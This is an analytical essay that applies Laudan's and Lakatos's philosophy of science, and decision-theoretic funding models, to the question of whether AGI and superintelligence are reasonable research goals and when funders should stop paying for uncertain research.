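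Laudan rejects all of these goals because he takes acting rationally to mean choosing actions that one has good reason to think will promote one's ends. If no action could promote a goal, or nobody could tell whether an action had helped, the goal gives no guidance. In a later paper, quoted in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006), Laudan says that keeping a goal one believes to be unrealizable in principle "makes nonsense of the notion of rational action".

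Iranzo points out that a goal isn't utopian just because everyone has failed to reach it so far, but Laudan thinks repeated failure can be a reason to reconsider it. Followers of Descartes wanted science to explain everything by intelligible causes, and they objected to Newton's theory because it let bodies act on each other at a distance. By the 1740s, they could not show that action by contact was any more intelligible, and every physical theory had relied on some similarly suspect notion, so it became more reasonable to give up the demand for intelligible causes. Similarly, the failure to reach human-level AI in the seventy years since the Dartmouth proposal is a reason to re-examine either the goal or the methods, but it doesn't prove that the goal is utopian.

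Passing the test doesn't make a goal worthwhile either. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, points out that the goal "gather data at random" passes easily, even though Laudan also requires a set of aims to be consistent. Laudan therefore added that new aims for science must preserve much of the work that people already regard as exemplary, though Cíntora asks how much is enough.

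### Ideals that nobody can reach

Cíntora mainly objects that Laudan confuses promoting a goal with achieving it. No society will be perfectly just, but a society can become more just, so the ideal still helps people choose between policies. Cíntora concedes that it may be irrational to pursue a goal that people can neither reach nor approach, but considers such goals uncommon. In a later paper, *Are Impossible Goals Rational?* (2006), Cíntora states more exactly that an impossible goal can be rational if it is valuable and "approachable without a known limit".

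In a passage that Iranzo quotes, Laudan rejects a goal if nobody can detect when it "has been realized, or is coming closer to realization". The natural reading is that a way to detect progress would be enough to meet this standard. Laudan still rejected truth as a goal, so he apparently thought that scientists can't detect progress towards it either. Iranzo disagrees, and compares truth with equality and freedom, which are legitimate political aims even though nobody expects to realize them completely.

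Nicholas Rescher defended the pursuit of unattainable goals in his 1987 book *Ethical Idealism*, a study of "the nature and function of ideals", as quoted in McConnell (1989), *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher*. Rescher (2008), in *The Uneasy Union of Ideality and Pragmatism in Inquiry*, holds that ideals are unrealizable by nature, but that pursuing them can bring enormous practical benefit. On this view, an ideal is justified by what people gain from pursuing it. A sailor who steers by the North Star never gets nearer to it, but may reach port. Agassi (1981), in *On pursuing the unattainable*, also holds that it can be rational to attempt the impossible, but adds that not every impossible aim is reasonable.

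Freedman thinks it can be rational to promote a goal that is unrealizable in principle if people believe it is worthwhile. Her examples include world peace, the eradication of all disease, and never fighting with one's mother. She also denies that Laudan's rule is a permanent requirement of rationality. A scientific community could instead require its goals to be fundable, testable or practical, and some achievable goals would then be irrational to pursue by its standards. People who share standards can decide rationally when to abandon an aim, but she thinks there is no neutral way to rank the standards of groups that disagree. This describes part of the dispute about AGI quite well. An investor who wants a return and a scientist who wants a testable theory could agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether its goal is reasonable.

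### Personal ideals and engineering targets

Cíntora's examples of admirable idealists are mostly people who bore the consequences of their ideals themselves. Socrates accepted a death sentence when he could have fled Athens, and the 5th-century hermit St Simeon Stylites lived on top of a column for decades in search of salvation. Cíntora argues that striving for an ideal can be rational partly because it gives people lasting self-respect. Self-respect is a poor reason to spend billions of dollars of other people's money, even if it may be a good reason to live as a hermit. An ambitious goal may motivate a laboratory's staff, but the laboratory still has to show that their work is worth the money.

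Cíntora also argues that people have to aim at the ideal itself because nobody knows how much of something like self-knowledge would be enough. But engineers can often work out how much is enough. Suppose that halving a system's error rate is worth $80 million and costs $10 million, and that each further halving is worth half as much and costs twice as much. The second halving is worth $40 million and costs $20 million, but the third is worth $20 million and costs $40 million. The company should therefore stop after two, even though it could keep getting closer to zero errors indefinitely.

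The argument about approaching a goal also applies to engineering, provided that partial success is worth something. Cíntora accepts that Laudan's advice would be sound if anything less than complete success were complete failure. A translation program becomes more useful with every mistake its developers remove, but a bridge that spans 90% of a river is useless. AGI is more like the translation program, because systems that fall short of it already do valuable work. The case for ASI is more mixed. Weaker systems may bring many benefits along the way, but if curing some disease requires an ASI, a programme that stops short of one won't produce that cure.

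In a shorter version of the same paper, for the World Congress of Philosophy, Cíntora complains that Laudan doesn't distinguish very difficult goals from impossible ones. Cíntora's example is a Soviet dissident in the 1950s who fought for political freedom with almost no chance of success. Laudan could reply that no law of nature prevented the Soviet Union from collapsing, as it did in 1991, so the dissident's goal wasn't unreasonable by his definition.

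The distinction is still crucial for engineering, but Laudan's test is too lenient there. It covers whether logic or physics rules a goal out, but not whether present methods can reach it or how much it would cost. A plan to build a city on Mars by 2030 breaks no law of physics, but anyone deciding whether to fund it would need to know much more.

Cíntora also defends vague goals, arguing that people can approach them by ruling out what clearly doesn't fit. Someone can become wiser by avoiding foolish decisions without being able to define wisdom. Engineers often work this way. A developer who sees that a model forgets what users taught it yesterday can try to fix the problem without settling what AGI means. This is a good answer to the objection that a vague goal can't guide research, but it doesn't help investors or the public decide whether a company has kept its promise.

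### Universal AI, AGI and superintelligence

Iranzo thinks Laudan is too quick to reject ambiguous goals. Scientists mean several things by "simplicity", such as fewer kinds of entity or easier calculations. Iranzo would treat these as separate goals and test each one, an approach that also works for AI.

Universal AI is demonstrably utopian, because no computer can run AIXI. Under a strict reading of Laudan's test, it is therefore an unreasonable goal, even though it is about as well defined as a goal can be. Under Cíntora's condition it might be reasonable, because approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power. Physics limits how much computing anyone can do, but nobody knows how close to universal AI a machine could come within that limit.

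Equal steps towards universal AI take rapidly growing amounts of computing power. As with the error rate, a developer would eventually reach a step that cost more than it was worth. Genewein and colleagues use universal AI as the end of a scale for measuring machines, which makes more sense than treating it as something for a company to build. Iranzo draws a similar distinction between a value, which is a worthy property, and a goal, which people act to bring about.

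AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense, a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, is a much more reasonable goal. Ordinary people already perform at that level, so logic and physics allow it unless Penrose or another impossibility theorist is right. People are also concrete examples of what the goal requires. To test whether a system had reached it, researchers could fix a list of 200 tasks, give them to a representative sample of adults, and see whether the system matched the median on more than 100. A different list might give a different answer, but researchers can solve this problem by publishing the list in advance.

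ASI is harder to judge. Google DeepMind's definition is unusually specific about the experts a system must outperform, and no known law prevents a system from outperforming them on problems in general. But nobody is going to run the comparison. Paying 20,000 experts $200,000 a year each for ten years would cost $40 billion for one problem. The experts may also use only the technology and learning of 2010, and they couldn't forget what they had learned since. Comparing the system with past projects instead would be unfair, because it would probably have read about their results.

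People could still recognise a clear case of ASI. If a machine solved ten famous problems in different sciences within a year, after large research communities had failed for decades, few people would insist on comparing it with the 20,000 experts. They could also detect progress by comparing systems with single experts, then small teams, then whole companies. ASI therefore passes the test if being able to detect progress is enough, but not if people must be able to tell precisely when a system becomes superintelligent.

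The table adds some other definitions of the same goals.

| Goal | Do logic and physics allow it? | Could anyone tell when they had reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal AI | No | Not exactly, because nobody can compute the score |
| A machine that solves every problem | No, because some problems are undecidable | No finite test could cover every problem |
| AGI: the median human on most cognitive tasks | Almost certainly | Yes, with an agreed list of tasks |
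| AGI: $100 billion in profit | Yes | Yes, from the accounts |
| ASI: better than tens of thousands of experts | Probably | Only in clear cases |
| ASI: better than every individual on essentially all cognitive tasks | Probably | Yes for many tasks, by testing the best people |

The profit target passes Laudan's test more easily than any other goal in the table, although a company could reach it without building anything intelligent. A company could also make its goal more reasonable by this standard by choosing a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. Passing the test therefore means little unless the definition includes whatever made people want AGI.

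### Whether anyone could prove that a system is an AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no procedure can correctly decide which systems are AGIs. If that ruled out every useful test, AGI would be an epistemically utopian goal no matter how carefully people defined it.

Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, which include learning new tasks, combining skills, using tools, and knowing how likely one is to succeed. The most basic condition is breadth:

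$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$, which specifies how often each task comes up. The score $\Pi$ measures how well the agent $A$ performs the task within a budget $B$ of time, computing power and other resources. The agent must score at least $\theta$ on all but a small fraction $\delta$ of the tasks it meets.

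The "relativity" in the title refers to the result that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. This is correct, and a good reason to distrust anyone who announces AGI without naming a set of tasks. Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors", but a forecast makes sense if it specifies the tasks, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did.

Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof doesn't show this because it uses a change larger than $\delta$. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. A change that affects less than 4% of the distribution can't push the failure rate above 5%, so the system still meets the breadth condition. Only a system at the edge of the definition is as fragile as Majumdar claims. A companion result,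 that universal robustness is impossible, contains a plainer mistake. One step needs $1 \le 1 - \delta_{rb}$, where $\delta_{rb}$ is the share of tasks on which a small change may make the system do much worse. This is false because Majumdar's definition requires $\delta_{rb}$ to be above zero.

The main result relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program was an AGI. Somebody could write a program that first runs another program, $P$, and behaves like an AGI only after $P$ finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether $P$ ever finishes, which would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

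The budget in Majumdar's definition blocks this argument. If $P$ is still running when the time limit expires, the agent has failed the task, even if $P$ would have finished later. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, a checker can in principle run the agent on every task and count the failures. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that always stay within a budget.

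Even without a time limit, the theorem would still allow ordinary testing. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but researchers only need good evidence about the particular system they are testing. People can prove that many particular programs finish, although no single method works for every program.

Majumdar separately argues that no finite set of test results can settle the matter for every possible distribution of tasks. This is a real difficulty in borderline cases, because it would take hundreds of billions of randomly chosen tasks to distinguish reliably between a failure rate of exactly 5% and one of 5.0001%. Clear cases need far fewer tasks. A system that really failed on 5% of tasks would have a $0.95^{100}$ chance, or about 0.6%, of passing 100 randomly chosen tasks in a row. Medical researchers accept the same kind of uncertainty when they approve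 a vaccine after testing it on a sample of people.

Cíntora asks whether Laudan's test requires an infallible way to recognise success. If it does, AGI fails the test, but so does almost every practical goal, including a safe vaccine. If good evidence is enough, researchers can test for AGI as long as they choose tasks that represent the work they care about and keep those tasks out of the training data.

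Majumdar also concludes that recursive self-improvement makes no sense if an AI has to certify that its successor is an AGI. But a laboratory can improve its systems without such a certificate, just as evolution produced human intelligence without one. The laboratory only needs tests that pick the better of two models more often than not, and it can correct some of its mistakes later.

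## When a research programme is failing

Researchers can have a reasonable goal and still make no progress towards it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known way to tell whether a line of research is failing. He wanted to improve on the view of his colleague Karl Popper, who held that scientists should drop a theory once observations refute it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein produced a better one.

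### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. Every programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A programme also has a protective belt of other assumptions, which in Newton's case included how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how telescopes work. Scientists need the belt to predict anything, since nobody can work out where Mars will be tonight from the laws alone. When a prediction fails, they change assumptions in the belt and keep the core.

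In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagines a planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling on the first one, then calculates where it must be and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If the telescope shows nothing, perhaps a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet, and a satellite can check. If the satellite finds no cloud, the theory behind its instruments may be wrong.

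Each of these explanations gives astronomers something to look for that they had no other reason to expect, even though together they may sound like a series of excuses. If the satellite finds the cloud, the Newtonian has turned a failed prediction into a discovery. Blaming an undetectable force would have protected the law just as well, but without predicting anything.

A programme is progressive if its new versions keep predicting new facts and observations confirm at least some of them. It is degenerating if its new versions only accommodate known facts, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos cites the return of Halley's comet as a success for Newton's programme. Edmond Halley predicted that the comet, seen in 1682, would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme is Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would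 occur in the most industrially developed society. It occurred in Russia instead, and Marxists explained why afterwards.

A fact that people already knew can count in a programme's favour if nobody designed the hard core to explain it. Lakatos eventually accepted this amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar. Under it, general relativity gets credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because Einstein devised the theory to solve other problems.

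Lakatos was also suspicious of changes that work but don't follow from the programme's own plan of research. For example, in 1900 the physicist Max Planck corrected a formula for the radiation that hot bodies give off. Planck was dissatisfied with his new formula because he regarded it as arbitrary, and Lakatos thought this dissatisfaction was rational.

### How long to wait

Programmes can recover after long periods of failure. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades finding better ways to purify them. As Lakatos recounts, the chemist Jean Stas got tired of this and concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that atoms of one element can have different weights. Roughly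 three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Chemists had failed to separate the two kinds because both react in the same way.

Lakatos concludes that there was never a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme. But he also says that the crucial step was a by-product of a distant programme, and that Prout's supporters lacked the imagination to try physical methods of separation. The idea therefore recovered because of work outside the programme, not because its supporters persisted with it.

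Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that a standard like this never gives anyone a reason to stop unless it has a time limit. Supporters of a failing programme can always say that its recovery is still to come. But a time limit would make people abandon programmes that were about to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an embarrassing case from IQ research. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, argued that the programme that explained differences between groups' scores by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

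Lakatos replied that people may rationally stick to a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor public record. He wrote that playing a risky game can be rational and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He added that they would mostly have to persist in private. Journals should refuse their papers, and "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." He admitted in a footnote that such decisions require common sense and that people must be able to appeal against them.

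That advice is stricter than the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says Lakatos declined to tell grant-giving agencies what to do. It also weakens his answer to Feyerabend. A chemist with a small laboratory might carry on without a grant, but a programme that needs a data centre would end if every funder followed his advice. The encyclopedia describes Feyerabend's objection as an open problem. The objection doesn't undermine the demand for an honest record, because people can record how a programme is doing without agreeing on when to stop it.

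### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan, whose test for unreasonable goals came later, suggested instead comparing research traditions by the number and importance of the problems they have solved, minus the difficulties they have created. A solved problem counts whether or not anyone predicted the solution, and a tradition may gradually change even its central assumptions.

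Laudan thinks scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems overall, but that it is always rational to pursue one that is progressing faster than its rivals. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems, two of them in the past decade, and a new one has solved 20 equally important problems, 15 of them in the past decade. A scientist can rely on the old tradition and still choose to work on the new one. Laudan cites Galileo's physics, which at first explained much less than Aristotle's but quickly solved some problems that Aristotle's followers couldn't.

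Nobody has an agreed way to count problems. Predicting the shapes of proteins could count as one problem or millions. A new tradition may also progress quickly only because it has started with the easy problems. A high rate of progress is therefore a reason to continue for now, and people have to keep checking the rate.

Later philosophers have looked for signs of promise other than speed. In *Epistemic Justification in the Context of Pursuit* (2014), Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer ask how much a young theory could explain, how well its parts fit together, and whether its supporters have a plan for dealing with its problems. Šešelja and Erik Weber applied this approach to continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it, partly because he couldn't explain what moved the continents. They argue that it was irrational to dismiss the theory as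 unworthy of pursuit, whether or not anyone should have accepted it yet. Šešelja, Straßer and Laszlo Kosolosky add that whether an idea is worth pursuing depends on who would do the work and what they want from it, so it could be worth one group's time but not a whole field's.

### Do shifting definitions show that AGI research is degenerating?

In 2026, Longmire, an independent researcher, used Lakatos's criterion to argue that AGI research is degenerating. Longmire submitted the argument to the online forum LessWrong in a post adapted from a longer preprint, and disclosed some AI help with the drafting. LessWrong's automated filter then rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing. The argument has no institutional backing or peer review, but it is still worth examining because it makes a common complaint more specific.

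Longmire describes four stages. Before 2020, AGI meant human-level intelligence across cognitive domains, and the Turing test was the benchmark. When language models began to pass informal versions of that test without being able to reason or plan, researchers moved to scales of ability such as Morris's levels. Longmire counts this change as progressive because it predicted measurable improvement. In 2024, models reached top scores on existing benchmarks while many business projects that used them failed, and OpenAI defined AGI by economically valuable work. Finally, Chen and colleagues declared in a *Nature* commentary that AGI already existed, under a definition that left out autonomy and embodiment. Longmire concludes that supporters now shrink the definition after each disappointment instead of predicting what comes next.

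There is good evidence that people disagree about what AGI means. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, calls the definitions "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. But this disagreement doesn't show that the definitions have weakened over time, and Longmire's chronology has a serious mistake. OpenAI published its economic definition in its Charter in 2018, so it can't have been a response to disappointments in 2024. Nilsson had proposed his employment test even earlier, in 2005. Some later definitions are also stricter. Hendrycks and colleagues require a perfect score in ten domains, and several companies have raised their goal to superintelligence.

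The charge fits the *Nature* commentary better. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise object that flexibility in the real world has historically been central to AGI. However, Salvaggio (2026), who doesn't accept the commentary's conclusion, reports in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it judges machines by the standard people use for one another instead of demanding perfection. That is hardly a retreat, since the goal was always to match humans. Leaving out autonomy is more like a retreat, because Nilsson's jobs require plenty of it.

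Longmire offers a rival theory, under which current systems can only rearrange what they have learned and can't originate anything, and lists five predictions that the evidence supposedly confirms. One is that definitions of AGI will keep getting weaker, but Longmire supports it with the same four stages used to make the case, so it fails even Zahar's lenient test. Another is that systems will stop short of real generalisation on unfamiliar tasks, which Longmire supports with scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since scored highly on a later version of that benchmark. Longmire did specify that agents working reliably for long periods on genuinely new tasks would count as a recovery, and gave this a 20–25% chance within two years. Astra's results on small games are a step towards that, but the games are too short to show whether it can work reliably for long periods.

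### Predictions that came true

The best evidence against the charge comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power, data or size. Developers measure a language model's errors in predicting text by its "loss", and lower is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss, $L$, falls smoothly as the computing power used in training, $C$, increases:

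$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, because $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. Later that year, OpenAI reported that when it trained GPT-3, the trend continued over a further hundredfold increase in computing power, with only small deviations. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company said that shortly after training began, it had accurately predicted the model's final loss by extrapolating from models that used 10,000 times less computing power. Outsiders cannot verify the timing, because OpenAI published the prediction together with the result.

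Researchers at DeepMind made a prediction that is closer to what Lakatos had in mind. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra computing power on making models larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion, which implied that existing models were much too large for the amount of text they had learned from. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same computing power and did better on a wide range of tasks. The researchers had changed an assumption in the protective belt, which led to a new and rather surprising prediction that came true.

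Scaling laws have limits as evidence, however. They predict loss, and nobody can tell from the loss when a model will be able to run a shop or prove a theorem. Forecasts of such abilities have been much less accurate, in both directions. There is also no agreed explanation of why the exponent is 0.05, so a strict follower of Lakatos might compare the formula with Planck's, which also lacked a theoretical basis at first. But an unexplained regularity can be a good reason to continue, as it was for Planck, who soon found a basis for his formula and so began quantum physics.

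### Which programme is on trial?

Longmire and the defenders of scaling are largely judging different programmes. The table gives three candidates, with a plausible hard core for each.

| Programme | Hard core | Record |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | A machine can match human intelligence | Many forecasts of dates failed; the core alone predicts little that anyone can check |
| Deep learning | Large neural networks can learn abilities that programmers can't write down | Progressive, with many confirmed results |
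| Scaling language models | Larger models with more data and computing power will be enough for AGI | Loss fell as predicted; the claim about AGI remains unconfirmed |

AGI is the hardest of the three to judge. The Dartmouth proposers shared the goal with today's laboratories but hardly any of the methods. Hand-written rules and neural networks were rival programmes with the same aim, so one could degenerate while the other progressed. The success or failure of a particular method doesn't prove or refute the hard core in the first row. Laudan's concept of a research tradition fits AGI better, because a tradition can survive a complete change of methods. By his measure, the recent rate of progress makes AGI rational to pursue, even for someone who doubts that anyone will achieve it. But his rule for comparing progress doesn't account for cost, so it can't show how much anyone should spend.

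Whether the programme of scaling language models has failed depends on how narrowly its core is stated. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and give them tools and external memory. If the core was that predicting text on a large enough scale would produce AGI by itself, developers have abandoned it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Training by trial and error fits that claim very well. People can therefore choose the core afterwards to fit their verdict, with supporters choosing a broad one and critics a narrow one. Lakatos's account doesn't prevent this, because he accepts that people can often identify the content of a programme only with hindsight.

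His earlier work suggests another check, which doesn't require anyone to identify the core. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of starting with an exciting problem, how facts support scientific theories, and ending with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A programme degenerates this way when its members solve only problems they created themselves. AI researchers could be accused of the same thing if their systems did well only on benchmarks that AI researchers had designed. Answering mathematical questions that people were asking long before language models existed is much better evidence of progress, and so is doing work that customers would otherwise pay a person to do.

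Lakatos also judged programmes against their rivals. LeCun expects more from world models than from language models. If world models began to learn physical tasks from far less data, as he hopes, language models could fall behind even if they kept improving at their present rate.

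## When to stop funding uncertain research

Given a few numbers, economists can calculate the time limit that Feyerabend found missing from Lakatos's standard. They ignore past spending, which no later decision can recover, and continue only if the expected value of continuing exceeds the remaining cost. Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a drug and needs another $10 million to finish it. If the drug will earn $6 million, the company should stop. If it will earn $15 million, the company should finish, because it will lose $85 million on the whole project instead of the $90 million it would lose by stopping.

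The cost of continuing a programme includes whatever the money could achieve elsewhere. A promising rival can therefore be a reason to stop funding one that is still making progress.

### How long to search without success

Research is harder to judge than the drug because nobody knows whether the goal can be reached at all. In a simple model, the goal is attainable with probability $p$, where "attainable" means that the programme's present methods can reach it. If so, researchers reach it at a rate of $\lambda$ a year. Success is worth $V$, and research costs $c$ a year. The expected gain from research is $p\lambda V$ a year, so it is worth paying for as long as

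$$p > \frac{c}{\lambda V}$$

Each year without success makes it less likely that the goal is attainable. By Bayes' rule, after $t$ years of failure the odds are

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.1 (roughly a 10% chance of success each year if the goal is attainable), and, in millions of dollars, $V$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 20. The threshold is 20 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.2, which is odds of one to four. The odds start at one to one and fall to one to four after about 14 years, when the funder should stop. There is no point in paying for another year just to see what happens, because in this model $p$ can only fall until the research succeeds.

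| Value of success | Stop when $p$ falls to | Years without success | Total spent by then | Initial chance of abandoning an attainable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 14 | 277 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 39 | 778 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 62 | 1,243 | 0.1% |

When a new method appears, funders need to recalculate whether the research is worth funding. Decades of failure with hand-written rules lowered the probability that such rules could produce AGI, but were much weaker evidence about neural networks.

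### Very large prizes

In the table, each tenfold increase in the prize postpones stopping by more than 20 years. An advocate who promises a large enough prize can therefore justify decades of unsuccessful research.

This is not a defect if the prize is real. If success is worth 10,000 but the funder believes it is worth 1,000, the funder gives up after 14 years, and the project's expected net value at the start is about 3,500 instead of 4,400. Overestimating the prize also lowers the expected net value. If success is worth 1,000 but the funder believes it is worth 10,000, the funder carries on for up to 39 years, and the expected net value falls from about 161 to less than 3.

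In this example, underestimating the prize leads to a larger loss than overestimating it, so uncertainty about its value favours continuing. A funder who considers the two values equally likely should use the average, 5,500, and continue for about 33 years. Even a 1% chance that success is worth 1,000,000, with a 99% chance that it is worth 1,000, would justify about 40 years. But while each year of research provides evidence about $p$, there may be no evidence about $V$ until the programme succeeds. An inflated estimate of the prize could go uncorrected until then, so funders should get an independent estimate that leaves out any benefits a cheaper project could provide.

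A large prize also matters less if the research is expensive. If the prize $V$ and the cost $c$ are both ten times greater, the threshold doesn't change, and the funder should still stop after 14 years.

Supporters of a failing programme may say that the goal is attainable but further away than they thought. In the model, this means lowering $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, each year of failure is weaker evidence that the goal is unattainable, but each year of research is also less valuable. With a prize of 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the funder should stop after only 8 years. With a prize of 10,000, the funder should continue for about 64 years instead of 39. Slower expected progress therefore justifies longer funding only when the prize is very large.

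### Milestones

Partial successes can raise $p$. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of reaching some milestone if the goal is attainable and a 30% chance if it isn't. Reaching the milestone doubles the odds that the goal is attainable. If a funder was about to stop at odds of one to four, the odds rise to one to two, which makes $p$ about 0.33, and it would take another seven years of failure for them to fall back to the threshold. Missing the milestone multiplies the odds by 40/70, which lowers $p$ from 0.2 to 0.125.

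A milestone can be informative without being impressive. Even an impressive one shouldn't change the funder's odds that the goal is attainable if researchers were equally likely to reach the milestone either way. Mastering chess turned out to be much less informative about AGI than Newell and his colleagues had expected. Two milestones that would each double the odds multiply them by four only if they provide separate evidence, so high scores on two similar benchmarks may count for little more than a high score on one.

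Milestones can also provide good news before the final success. A funder whose estimate has fallen slightly below the threshold might therefore pay for one more cheap test, in case the result raises the estimate above it again.

### Paying in stages

The ability to continue a project later, once more is known, has what economists call option value. Suppose a $10 million study has a 20% chance of showing that a product will earn $300 million and an 80% chance of showing that it will earn nothing. Developing the product would cost another $90 million. A company that had to commit to the whole project at the start would lose $40 million on average. If it could stop after the study, it would gain $32 million on average, although four times out of five it would lose the $10 million it spent on the study.

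Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived a rule for projects that pay off only when complete but that a funder can stop at any point. Let $C$ be the expected cost of finishing, $\mu$ the expected benefit, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. They assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution and that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should continue if

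$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,], \qquad Y \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The right-hand side is the average of all values of $Y$ that are at least $\mu$. Suppose finishing will cost 100. A funder who couldn't stop would need an expected benefit of at least 100. With the option to stop, the minimum is about 79 if the standard deviation is 50, about zero if it is 125, and about −104 if it is 200. An expected benefit can be negative because the new technology might turn out worse than the existing one, in which case the funder would stop before finishing it.

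It can therefore be right to fund the next stage of a project that will probably never be finished. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the spending, because the benefit comes from learning something and being willing to act on it. A funder who will carry on whatever happens still needs an expected benefit of 100. Roberts and Weitzman add that if researchers can choose the order of the work, they should start with the stages that reveal the most per dollar. For an aircraft, that might mean testing small models in a wind tunnel before building a prototype.

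Their model covers only gradual progress, while the simpler one covers only sudden breakthroughs. Most research involves both, so the models are rough guides at best.

### Tests fixed in advance

People can judge more honestly what a result would mean before they have seen it. Afterwards, supporters may call any success a milestone and any failure irrelevant. George Heilmeier, a former director of the US defence research agency DARPA, wrote eight questions for researchers to answer about a proposed project. The first seven, as listed in DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, cover what the researchers are trying to do, how it is done today, what is new about their approach, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The eighth is about "the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success". UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism* advises applicants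 to include progress checks as well as a way to recognise final success.

The Heilmeier Catechism, DARPA's list of eight questions for evaluating proposed research, includes no question about what result would end the project. A funder could add one, and could also ask how likely the researchers would be to pass each of the project's mid-term and final tests if its goal were unattainable. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet on AI progress also sets its tests in advance, but no laboratory will lose funding if Brundage loses.

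Developers may train a system to pass a fixed test without improving it in other ways, and the test may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Funders can keep some tasks secret, and they can replace a bad test as long as they do so before they know the next result.

### Why people stop too late

Staged funding works only if funders stop when results are poor. Alabama senator Jeremiah Denton said in 1981 that ending a waterway project after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes this as an example of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it.

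"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" describes an experiment in which students imagined running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish. When another group considered spending $1 million to start such a project, with the rival's plane already on sale, only 10 of 60 agreed.

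The second group might have thought that a $1 million plane would be inferior, so Arkes and Blumer asked a third group about starting a $10 million project. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But this group had to spend ten times as much as the students who only had to finish the plane. No two of these groups were offered the same plane for the same further cost, so the comparisons can't show exactly how much of the difference came from past spending.

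A field experiment avoids this problem. The ticket seller at a university theatre randomly charged people the full $15 for a season ticket or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Because the discounts were random, a greater love of theatre is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the experiment included only 54 people, and there was no significant difference in the second half of the season.

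Past spending may also distort the estimates funders put into a formula. Students asked to imagine they had almost finished the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those asked to imagine they hadn't started. A funder who follows the stopping rule exactly could still stop too late because their estimate of $p$ is too high.

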